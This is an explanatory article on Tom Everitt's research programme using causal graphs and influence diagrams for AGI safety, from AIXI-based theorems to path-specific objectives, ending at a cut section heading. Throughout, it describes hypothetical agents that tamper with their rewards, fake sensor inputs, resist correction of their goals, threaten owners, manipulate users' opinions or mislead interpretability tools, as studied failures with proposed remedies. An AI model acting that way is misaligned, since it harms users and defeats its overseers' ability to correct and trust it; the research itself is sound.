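# Tom Everitt's case for causality as a foundation for AGI safety

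## From AIXI to causal graphs, 2014–2018

Tom Everitt is a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who leads the Causal Incentives Working Group. Everitt joined DeepMind after writing a PhD thesis on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. AGI is AI that can match or surpass humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AGI safety studies how to keep such a system working towards the goals people intended.

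Everitt argues that incentives, agency and human control are causal concepts. For example, whether a system has an incentive to disable its off switch depends on what its actions can cause and what it gains from the result. Causal models describe which variables affect which, and what happens when someone changes one of them, so he thinks they can serve as a common formal language for safety questions. The early papers mostly used the mathematics of an idealised agent called AIXI, which causal graphs gradually replaced.

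### AIXI

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward as it acts, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter's AIXI is the theoretical extreme of this idea. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment ν that a computer program could produce. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. One extra bit of program halves the weight, so simple environments count for more. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them well. AIXI follows the policy π (a rule that picks an action after any history) with the highest weighted sum

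Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in ν.

No program can compute K, so nobody can build AIXI exactly. AIXI appeals to safety theorists because it defines optimal behaviour without specifying how the agent is built. They can then prove which actions an optimal agent selects, and in that sense what its goals are. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) defended this level of abstraction by arguing that agents may approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent.

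A pure reward maximiser that can seize control of its reward signal gains more by doing so than by performing its task. This failure is known as wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, includes an example and describes wireheading as almost by definition the rational choice for such an agent.

### When an agent keeps its goals

The self-modification paper models an agent that can rewrite itself. Each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. A utility function scores each history, and reward is a special case. The running example is a chess agent that plays through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that resets its utility function to "return 1", after which every outcome counts as perfect.

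Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compared three ways of doing so.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Current or later policy | Setting utility to a constant 1 is optimal |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Current policy | Indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
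| Realistic | Its current one | The policy it will have then | Later policies still act optimally by the original utility function |

The realistic chess agent foresees that a future self with constant utility would have no reason to win. That future scores badly under the agent's present utility function, so the agent does not use the command. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains from it. The 2016 theorem drops that condition and covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

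Keeping the original goal has drawbacks as well as benefits. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent resists their attempts to fix it. If learning would change the utility function, the agent prefers to stop learning. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions are self-modifications. Because the theorem protects only the utility function, the chess agent could still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

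### Corrupted evidence and corrupted rewards

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this kind of sensor tampering. In their model, a principal observes the world state s and issues a true reward u(s). The agent receives only an observed reward r, which may differ from u(s) if the agent has interfered with its sensor. The agent does not know the principal's utility function u and uses r as evidence about it.

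That change alone achieves nothing, because such an agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does. Suppose a chess agent thinks losing is twice as likely to be worth −1 as +1, while a neutral outcome is worth 0 either way. Its best plan is to lose on purpose with its sensor stuck at 1. It would take a reward of 1 after a loss as proof that losing is good, so the agent manufactures evidence for the easier goal.

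Everitt and Hutter's remedy restricts which actions the agent may take. The agent holds a belief B(r | s) about what its sensor will show in state s, and a belief C(r | s) about what reward s deserves, given its uncertainty about u. It may take only actions for which B and C agree in every state that could follow. A stuck sensor fails the test, since B makes a reward of 1 nearly certain and C does not. For the permitted actions, the value formula simplifies to

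V(a) = Σ_s,u B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

and r has dropped out. The chess agent now values losing at −1/3 and the neutral outcome at 0, so it no longer tries to lose. Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which a faulty sensor showed the maximum reward of 3, while under most settings the restriction left the other agent only states with a working sensor. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and requires B and C to agree wherever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter called the results a tentative starting point, and left open how to construct such beliefs in general.

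In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) widened the problem to any gap between the observed reward and the reward the designers intended. In one real case they described, an agent in a boat-racing game had learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race.

Their first result is an impossibility theorem. Any world with true rewards R(s) between 0 and 1 has a mirror world with true rewards 1 − R(s). With no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, the mirror world can have a corruption function that makes its observed rewards identical to the first world's. The agent then cannot tell the two worlds apart, and its true rewards in them over t steps add up to t, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Therefore no policy can have a worst-case regret (its shortfall against the best policy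 for that world) less than half that of the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues assumed that some states were certified safe, that at most q states were corrupt, and that the agent could move about freely. Even under these assumptions, they constructed cases with n risky states in which a reward maximiser loses 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, out of a maximum of 1. An agent that pursues true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence does equally badly.

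An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt reading. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state while in another, for instance from stories or from a supervisor's evaluation of some other situation. If the agent can observe each state's reward from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states, which is enough for a majority vote to give the correct value, it learns the true rewards in finite expected time. The average regret of an agent that pursues true reward then falls to zero. These results assume that corruption depends on the state the agent is in, not on the state it is learning about. That assumption fits a broken sensor but not a supervisor who consistently misjudges certain situations, and the paper suggests that such cases need different assumptions.

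### Causal graphs and interventions

All these results depend on whether an action can affect a utility function, a sensor or a reward reading. Everitt and his co-authors devised new notation for each result, but causal graphs can express all of these influences in a single notation. A causal graph is a loop-free diagram of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y.

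Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, explained the notation with a burglar alarm, an example inspired by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar (B) or an earthquake (E) can set off the alarm (A), and the alarm prompts a call (C) from the security company. The arrows run from B and E to A, and from A to C. The joint probability splits into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

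P(B, E, A, C) = P(B) · P(E) · P(A | B, E) · P(C | A)

Suppose a burglar (B) comes on 1% of nights and always triggers the alarm (A), and an earthquake (E) triggers it on 1% of the other nights. Someone who hears the alarm should put the chance of a burglar at about 50%. Someone who switches it on themselves should leave the chance at 1%, because they know why it is ringing. The alarm company is just as likely to call in both cases. Switching the alarm on is an intervention, written do(A = on). To calculate its effects, one deletes the factor P(A | B, E), which cuts the arrows into A, and sets A to "on" in the remaining factors.

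Everitt was using causal models before the papers on self-modification and wireheading. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) criticised the "dualistic" model, in which the agent is separate from its environment and influences it only through its actions. If the agent is part of the environment, some hidden state s may affect both its action a and its next percept e. The action is then evidence about s as well as a way to influence e. Evidential decision theory uses that evidence by weighing outcomes by P(e | a), whereas causal decision theory excludes it by using P(e | do(a)).

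Evidential and causal decision theory disagree in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. Evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box because that choice is evidence that the million is there, while causal theory recommends taking both because the choice cannot change the contents.

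Everitt and colleagues extended evidential and causal decision theory to agents that act repeatedly. They found two natural versions of evidential theory, depending on whether the agent treats its next action or its whole future policy as evidence, but only one of causal theory. They endorsed neither theory, because each does worse than the other on some problems. They also pointed out that causal graphs omit logical connections, such as the one that makes an agent and an opponent running the same program choose the same action.

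### The June 2018 report

The 2018 report on the alignment problem, which Everitt signed with both a DeepMind and a university affiliation, combines causal graphs with the AIXI tradition. It defines the value of a policy as

V(π) = E[u | do(π)]

The expectation uses the agent's belief, a weighted mixture of possible environments. That mixture can include all computable environments, as AIXI's does. The term do(π) comes from causal modeling and means that an intervention makes the agent's actions follow π.

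Everitt and Hutter objected that the standard frameworks, including Hutter's own, treat the agent as separate from its environment. A real environment can affect an agent by routes other than its observations, for example by damaging its hardware, and an intelligent agent may be able to use such a route to change its own reward function. Everitt and Hutter therefore included the agent's policy in the graph, with a separate node for each time step. The node πₜ₊₁ receives arrows from the earlier policy πₜ, the state sₜ and the action aₜ, so the graph represents self-modification as a causal path from an action to a later policy.

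With these arrows in place, there are two ways to intervene on a policy. The first sets the policy only at time t, so later policies can still change according to the arrows. An agent that plans this way anticipates its own corruption and tries to prevent it, like the realistic agent of 2016. The second sets the policy at t and at every later step, which cuts the arrows into the later policy nodes. An agent that plans this way ignores the possibility of corruption, as the ignorant agent did. Making this distinction had required two specially written value functions, but now it requires only a choice of intervention.

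In the report, Everitt and Hutter also use the graph as a checklist. For each node, a designer asks whether it could be misspecified or misleading, and whether the agent's actions could corrupt it. In one hypothetical case, an automated system administrator discovers a variable in memory that tracks its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it again. In the graph, this is an arrow from the action directly to the reward signal. As a countermeasure, Everitt and Hutter propose that the agent imagine future sequences of actions and observations and score them with its current reward function, instead of predicting the rewards it will receive. The agent then gains nothing by corrupting the later reward signal or reward function, although it can still gain by corrupting its observations.

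Similar problems return when a human gives the rewards directly. A household robot might threaten to break one of its owner's vinyl records whenever the reward falls below the maximum. Everitt and Hutter saw more promise in a reward function that keeps learning from human data, provided the data is decoupled in the sense of the 2017 paper.

Practical agents are rarely perfect Bayesian reasoners, but Everitt and Hutter studied Bayesian agents partly because an intelligent agent has an incentive to move closer to that ideal. In their comparison, a neural network's possible settings correspond to a set of hypotheses, and its tendency to favour some settings corresponds to a prior belief. But a network does not update perfectly on new data, so they warned readers "not to over-interpret the implications of Bayesian results for practical agents".

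The countermeasure against reward corruption probably requires an agent with an explicit model of its environment, which can predict possible futures separately from scoring them. Many practical systems of the time, such as the game-playing algorithm DQN, learned only how much reward to expect from each action. Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to apply the countermeasure to such systems.

In August 2019 Everitt explained that one of the main goals of the work had been to find out whether reinforcement learning could be made safe, or whether safe AGI would need a rather different framework. Everitt began by sorting the problems with reinforcement learning into categories and working out which solutions applied to each. Causal graphs proved valuable for this in the thesis. Everitt later saw causal influence diagrams, which also mark an agent's decisions and its utility, as an even better foundation.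 Any problem corresponded to an undesired path in such a diagram, and basically all the solutions were ways of removing that path.

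## Reading an agent's incentives from a diagram, 2019–2021

The causal graphs in the June 2018 report show what an agent's actions can affect. Working out which of those effects benefit the agent also requires marking what it chooses and what it is trying to increase. Decision analysts had long drawn graphs with these marks, called influence diagrams, to help people make better decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used them to infer what an agent would seek to learn and to influence, given its objective.

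A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph with three kinds of node. The agent sets the decision nodes to maximise the expected sum of the utility nodes. The remaining nodes describe the rest of the situation. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before it decides.

The diagram records only which variables affect which. A full model adds a function for every node except the decisions, and the agent's policy supplies those for the decisions. Many models share the same diagram, so anything that follows from the diagram alone holds for all of them. The main theorems cover diagrams with a single decision, which can represent a classifier's prediction or a reinforcement learning agent's choice of a whole policy.

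### Four incentive concepts

The 2019 paper defined one incentive to observe a variable and another to intervene on it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which Everitt co-wrote, pointed out that these definitions include things an agent cannot do. By the second definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, though it has no way to do so. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) kept the two old concepts under their traditional names, value of information and value of control, and added two that take the agent's abilities into account.

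| Concept | A variable X has it if | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could get more utility by observing X before it decides | X can carry information about a utility the decision affects, beyond what the agent's other observations provide |
| Value of control | The agent could get more utility if it could also choose how X behaves | After deleting useless information links, a directed path leads from X to a utility |
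| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision | After deleting useless information links, a directed path leads from X to the decision |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's influence on X makes a difference to its utility | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility |

The test for value of information relies on a standard rule called d-separation. Information can travel along a path in either direction, but knowing a variable in the middle usually blocks it. The exception is a variable with two arrows on the path pointing into it, where knowing the variable opens the path. For example, either a burglar or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. The two are unrelated, but once someone hears the alarm, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. To apply the test, one adds a link from X to the decision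 and checks whether an open path joins X to a utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. An existing information link that fails this check is useless, and one deletes it before applying the next two tests.

Everitt and his co-authors illustrated the rule with a university that predicts applicants' grades. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. In the assumed diagram, race affects which high school students attend, which affects their education and, in turn, their grade. Gender affects none of these, so the information link from gender to the prediction is useless. The link from high school is useful, so a directed path remains from race through high school to the prediction. Race can therefore have a response incentive, and when it does, every optimal predictor is unfair in the sense that changing an applicant's race would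 change some predictions.

Race has no value of information here, because it adds nothing to what the predictor can learn from the high school. If the university hides the high school, the response incentive disappears but race gains value of information. The predictor would then use race if it got access to it, for example through an unexpected correlation with another input.

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a diagram fails the test, no model with that diagram has the incentive. Completeness means that if a diagram passes, at least one model with that diagram has it, so no other test based on the diagram alone could rule out more cases. When a diagram passes, whether a particular model has the incentive depends on that model's numbers.

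*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) proves completeness for the instrumental control incentive with a short construction. It starts with any path from the decision through X to a utility. The decision is 0 or 1, and every later variable on the path copies the one before it. The only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Holding X at the value it would have had under 0 lowers the utility to 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

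### A worked example

The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive compares two expected utilities. Let U be the agent's utility under an optimal policy, and let X_d be the value X would take if the agent made some other decision d. X has the incentive if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X held at X_d] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent has observed. Only X changes in this comparison. Everything else still follows from the agent's original decision.

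Suppose a recommender system shows a user either a balanced or a provocative post, and its utility is the number of clicks. The balanced post gets 5 clicks from its appeal, and the provocative post gets 4. The user's opinion adds 3 more clicks if it is extreme and none if it is moderate. Only the provocative post makes the user's opinion extreme.

The balanced post brings 5 + 0 = 5 clicks and the provocative post 4 + 3 = 7, so the provocative post is optimal. If the recommender showed the provocative post but the user's opinion were held at moderate, the value it would take under the balanced post, clicks would fall from 7 to 4. This difference means that opinion has an instrumental control incentive, which corresponds to the path in the diagram from post through opinion to clicks. Opinion also has value of control, since a recommender that could set opinions directly would show the balanced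 post to a user with an extreme opinion and get 8 clicks.

The incentive does not show how strongly the agent is motivated to influence a variable, or whether it will do so. If the bonus for an extreme opinion is 0.5 instead of 3, the recommender prefers the balanced post, by 5 clicks to 4.5. Opinion still has the incentive, because fixing it at extreme would raise clicks from 5 to 5.5. Everitt and his co-authors acknowledged that their results cannot be used to compare the strengths of incentives. They also noted that drawing the diagram requires knowing the causal relationships, although many of these follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective.

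Their remedy is to have the recommender maximise the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion. The balanced post then scores 5 and the provocative post 4, so the recommender shows the balanced one. No path leads through the influenced opinion to the new utility. But if the model learns from people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, its predictions no longer describe the original user, and the effect of manipulation returns through the training data. Everitt and his co-authors suggested training the model to predict the clicks each post would receive if a user saw it on its own. The remedy was an early example of what Everitt's group later called a path-specific objective.

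### Reward tampering

Everitt and his co-authors applied the same method to reward tampering in a paper released in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021. Reward tampering means getting more reward by changing the process that produces it rather than by doing the task. They treated each form of tampering as an undesired path from an action to the reward.

One form is tampering with the reward function itself. At each time step i the environment is in a state Sᵢ, the agent takes an action Aᵢ, and it receives the reward

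Rᵢ = R(Sᵢ; Θᵢ)

where Θᵢ stands for the current settings of the reward function. These settings are stored on a physical machine that the agent may be able to alter. The diagram therefore has two paths from the first action to the next reward. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ is the intended one, in which the agent improves the state of the world. In A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, it rewrites the reward function. Both S₂ and Θ₂ pass the test for an instrumental control incentive.

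The remedy, which already appeared in the 2018 report, is to score simulated futures with the current reward function. The reward becomes R(Sᵢ; Θ₁), so the path through Θ₂ to the reward R₂ disappears.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers. It can either deliver ten parcels or rewrite its reward function to pay 1,000 points for standing still. If the robot compares the rewards it expects to receive, it will rewrite the function, because 1,000 points is more than ten. A robot that scores both plans with its current function will deliver the parcels, since that function gives ten points for delivering them and none for standing still.

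A longer path may remain. If the robot will later act on whatever reward function it has at the time, changing Θ₂ changes its next action A₂, which changes the later state S₃ and therefore the reward R₃. A robot that takes this into account protects its reward function even from correction, like the realistic agent of 2016. If the robot instead plans as if its later actions will follow its current reward function, the path is removed, but the robot becomes as careless about accidental damage to that function as the ignorant agent.

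The other form of tampering leaves the reward function alone and falsifies its input. The robot might hold a photograph of delivered parcels in front of its camera. In the diagram, this is a path from action through observation to reward. One way to remove the path is to score the underlying state the agent's model predicts instead of what the camera shows. Everitt and his co-authors concluded that a combination of design principles can keep both forms of tampering from becoming instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to more reward. These remedies do not help if the original reward function rewards the wrong thing.

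### Comparing safety proposals

Proposals for safe AGI use different concepts, which makes them hard to compare. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew the main ones in the same notation. Two of these, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, aim to teach an agent a person's preferences. In reward modelling, the agent learns what to do from human feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and an agent pursue the same rewards, but only the human knows what they are. The diagrams show that preferences affect the reward directly in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but only through the feedback data in reward modelling.

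The same diagrams show how a system that answers questions can make its own predictions come true. If investors trust a system that predicts a company's stock will be worthless in a week, the prediction may bankrupt the company and earn the system full reward for accuracy. The undesired path leads from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. A design called a counterfactual oracle removes this path by scoring each answer against what would have happened if nobody had read the answer.

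All these diagrams treat the system as an agent that pursues its reward. Everitt and his co-authors acknowledged that this is "a kind of fiction" for a network that receives no reward after training. They argued that such a network still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so the fiction helps predict its behaviour. They also listed problems that the diagrams do not show clearly, such as limited reasoning ability and inputs designed to fool an imperfect system.

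### Changes that are side effects

The AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman challenged the recommender remedy in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). One difficulty is that an agent can change a variable without having any incentive to control it. Suppose opinion no longer affects clicks, and the provocative post's appeal rises from 4 to 6. The recommender now shows it because 6 is more than 5. Opinion has no instrumental control incentive, since no path leads from it to clicks, but the user still ends up with an extreme opinion.

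Their main example was a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, overrates the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, a designer might tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

This works if the expensive weapon is a sword that players use in the same way as the cheap one, but it may fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching the opponent also teaches the player how to fight with a mace, so the player's skills and ranking change together. The system's data never include a player who has learned to use the mace but still ranks the weapons as before. The data therefore fit two models equally well, one in which ranking drives purchases and one in which skill does. If the system learns the second model, resetting the ranking doesn't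 change its predictions, and it continues to promote the mace.

Everitt agreed that an agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive, but maintained that the concept captures instrumental goals, since an agent can have control of X as a subgoal only if the diagram permits the incentive. To distinguish this from control as a side effect, he and his co-authors changed the name from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than side effects, because an agent could learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating X. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties there. The new name does not solve the mace problem, which concerns what a system learns from its data and can arise even when the diagram is correct.

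A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post defended the remedy as a partial fix. Suppose a site has five posts to show in a row, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but if they do, they will click every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, against about 1 for five cat posts. A recommender that ignores its effect on opinions shows cats instead. The commenter added that real sites would struggle to estimate a user's original opinions, and that training on one post per user would leave much less data.

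Carey's thesis later added a concept for side effects, the impact incentive. A variable has one if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. In the side-effect example, opinion has an impact incentive when the balanced post is the baseline. A diagram is compatible with an impact incentive on a variable whenever that variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision. This covers the cases Armstrong and Gorman raised, but it means the diagram alone can rule out an impact incentive for very few of the variables the agent can affect.

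### Whether the method can provide assurance

In a 2021 online Q&A, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thought it was a good idea to apply this analysis to deployed reinforcement learning systems. He thought it could get researchers to think formally about incentives and make them more likely to reach correct conclusions. But he had three doubts about relying on it, and was somewhat more excited about Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory.

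Christiano expected most systems that people want to deploy to have problematic control incentives, so a test for them could not serve as a filter. Ryan Carey, Everitt's co-author, strongly agreed that nobody could remove them all. His more modest goal was to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and either show how to remove the incentive to control them or prove that this is impossible under realistic assumptions. A proof of impossibility could justify putting more resources into learning-based approaches.

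Another doubt was whether a general framework would add much. Christiano thought people would need to know in detail how an agent responds to its incentives, or at least exactly what those incentives are, and might not need the framework once they knew. Carey agreed that safety work sometimes needs more specific quantities, and said the group had discussed measuring the direction of an effect as well as its existence. That would describe the incentives more precisely, but it would not show how a trained network responds to them. The theorems are about optimal policies, and they don't establish whether training produces anything close to one.

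Christiano also argued that the method and its easy extensions missed too many important incentives to provide real assurance. In his example, system A predicts the world, and system B chooses actions that A predicts will turn out well. Together they have an incentive to manipulate the world, but Christiano did not see an easy way to express this in the formalism. Everitt replied that diagrams with several agents were meant for such cases, and was "pretty confident" of reaching a good account. Carey agreed that the existing concepts missed some incentives, and said the group had begun to study side effects. He also conceded that the group had done little on safety problems in the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's PhDs.

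The difficulty with several agents remained in 2023, when Everitt, Fox and colleagues described a common design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor's objective is to get a good score, and the critic's is to predict the reward accurately. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, but under the single-agent definition, it has no instrumental control incentive on that state.

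### Choosing the boxes

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objected that the choice of boxes in a diagram is arbitrary. The diagram must still fit the facts. In their comparison of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues explained that a directed path should lead from X to Y exactly when intervening on X could affect Y. But they agreed that the modeller can decide whether to merge variables, split them or leave some out.

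A diagram can hide the possibility of reward tampering if it puts the whole environment in one box, including the machine that stores the reward function. It then shows a single path, from action through environment to reward. Any useful agent has such a path, so the path doesn't indicate tampering. A second path, from action through the reward function to reward, appears only when the reward function has its own box.

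Merging boxes cannot hide a real incentive, however. If any part of the merged box lies on a path from the decision to a utility, so does the merged box. Merging can add a false incentive, because the agent may affect one part of a box while a different part affects its utility. A coarse diagram therefore gives too many warnings, and they may be too vague to act on. To get a useful warning about the reward function, a designer must already suspect that the agent could change it.

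## The wider claim about agency and control, 2022–2023

A modeller must know which parts of a system make decisions, and what goals those decisions serve, before drawing an influence diagram. In 2022 and 2023, Everitt and his collaborators looked for causal definitions of agency and of related ideas such as intent, manipulation and human control. In the abstract of an August 2022 talk, Everitt (2022) called causality "a useful formal framework for reasoning about AI risk".

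The argument starts from two causal relations. A system influences a variable if changing what the system does would change the variable, and it responds to a variable if changing the variable would change what the system does. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) arranged concepts built on these relations in a tree. An agent responds to changes in what its actions can influence. It intends an effect if that effect was its reason for acting. On one definition, manipulation is influence that is both intentional and covert. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Carey later described control in causal terms too, saying that calling a system controllable presumably means that its overseer's instructions have some causal effect on its actions.

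*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, the group's 2023 blog series, set out to explain how causality "underpins many critical aspects of safe AGI". This claim is about what the concepts mean and does not imply that causal models are enough to make a system safe. The group hoped its work would complement other research, including governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside a neural network.

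One reader asked why the list of causal concepts left out goals and preferences. Everitt replied that they were obviously very important, but he was not sure they were inherently causal. That doubt limits the claim, because several of the definitions need a goal as an input. A causal graph can represent a goal as a utility node, but it does not show whether the goal is good.

### What makes a system an agent

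*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

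Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3, so it should choose right.

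The ordinary diagram runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and from there to whether it gets the cheese. The test adds a mechanism node for each variable, which stands for how that variable depends on its causes. Here the three mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds that the cheese is on each side. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed and checks whether the policy changes. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, or if the mouse slips 75% of the time, the chances of getting the cheese by choosing left and by choosing right swap, so the mouse should choose left. Arrows therefore run to the policy from the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese. The mouse must be able to find out about each change, so the experimenter keeps the change in place over many runs and measures the policy after the mouse has finished learning.

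Two more experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adjusting to the cheese as well, so it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve. The procedure labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility.

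Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that no two agents share a utility. If a person and a robot both pursue the person's preferences, the procedure wrongly reports a single agent.

The test exposed a weakness in the group's earlier method. The remedy for a manipulative recommender relied on a model that predicts clicks. If engineers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the model, and retraining will then change the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not this happens. Kenton and colleagues wrote that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis". They concluded that such an analysis is trustworthy only if no mechanism except a policy depends on other mechanisms.

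The test also revealed an error in an ordinary diagram of the actor-critic system. The diagram, which Christiano had questioned privately in 2019, had failed to show the incentive to control the state of the world. It treats the critic as the only agent, but the test identifies the actor as a second agent. A coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward does show the incentive.

Carey, Fox and Everitt applied the test to a network whose trainers give feedback based partly on an interpretability tool. If the trainers changed how they give feedback and retrained the network, its internal workings would change, but the way those workings produce behaviour would not. The internal workings therefore count as the decision. The tool's output lies on a path from them to the feedback, so the network has an instrumental control incentive on that output. Training could favour internal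 workings that make the tool's output misleading.

### Thermostats and trained networks

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent under the definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treated most reinforcement learning systems in the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. They argued that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

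This answer suits the study of incentives, which concerns what training will favour. It is less useful for someone who has only the finished system and wants to know whether it is an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers an alternative test that ignores how a machine came about. A machine passes if one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs in a decision problem. But even a machine with no outputs, which cannot affect anything, can pass. Everitt was interested in what he called "proper agents", which adapt without a new round of evolution, design or training, but his ideas about them were only half-developed.

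In the series' post on agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree. They listed several dimensions, including how many options a system has, how much it influences, how quickly and effectively it adapts, and how consistently it pursues a long-term goal. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, pursues its goal more consistently than a person but has far fewer options. They left open how to combine these dimensions into one measure.

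Other researchers have taken up the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of agency on it, but also requires that a system be able to represent how its actions lead to outcomes.

### Objectives that ignore an effect

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned the recommender remedy into a general method for "delicate" variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A user's political opinions are an example, since designers may not want to decide which opinions a recommender should encourage.

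A path-specific objective scores an action a as if the delicate variable Z had the value it would take under a default action ā:

score(a) = E[U under action a, with Z held at Z_ā]

In the recommender example, the balanced post is the default, so the calculation holds the user's opinion at moderate. It doesn't count the 3 clicks that the provocative post would gain by making the user's opinion extreme, so the recommender shows the balanced post. Farquhar and colleagues showed that several earlier proposals work this way, including the remedy for reward tampering in which the current reward function scores future states.

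The agent can still react when a delicate variable changes for some other reason. In one demonstration, an agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long route and 10 points by a short route, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long route. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short route.

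An alternative is to penalise the agent for changing the delicate variable at all. This gives a recommender a reason to stop its users from developing new interests, because it is penalised for any departure from the expected opinions. A path-specific objective gives it no reason to change or preserve opinions.

The method is safe only if side effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to be harmful, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues called stability and thought would be hard to prove. In their simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article, the condition failed. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, which is the side-effect problem that Armstrong and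 Gorman had raised.

The designer also needs to know what would have happened to the delicate variable under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues noted that experiments alone cannot determine the required effects beyond a single time step. The designer then needs further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulator than in the real world.

### When a shutdown button protects people

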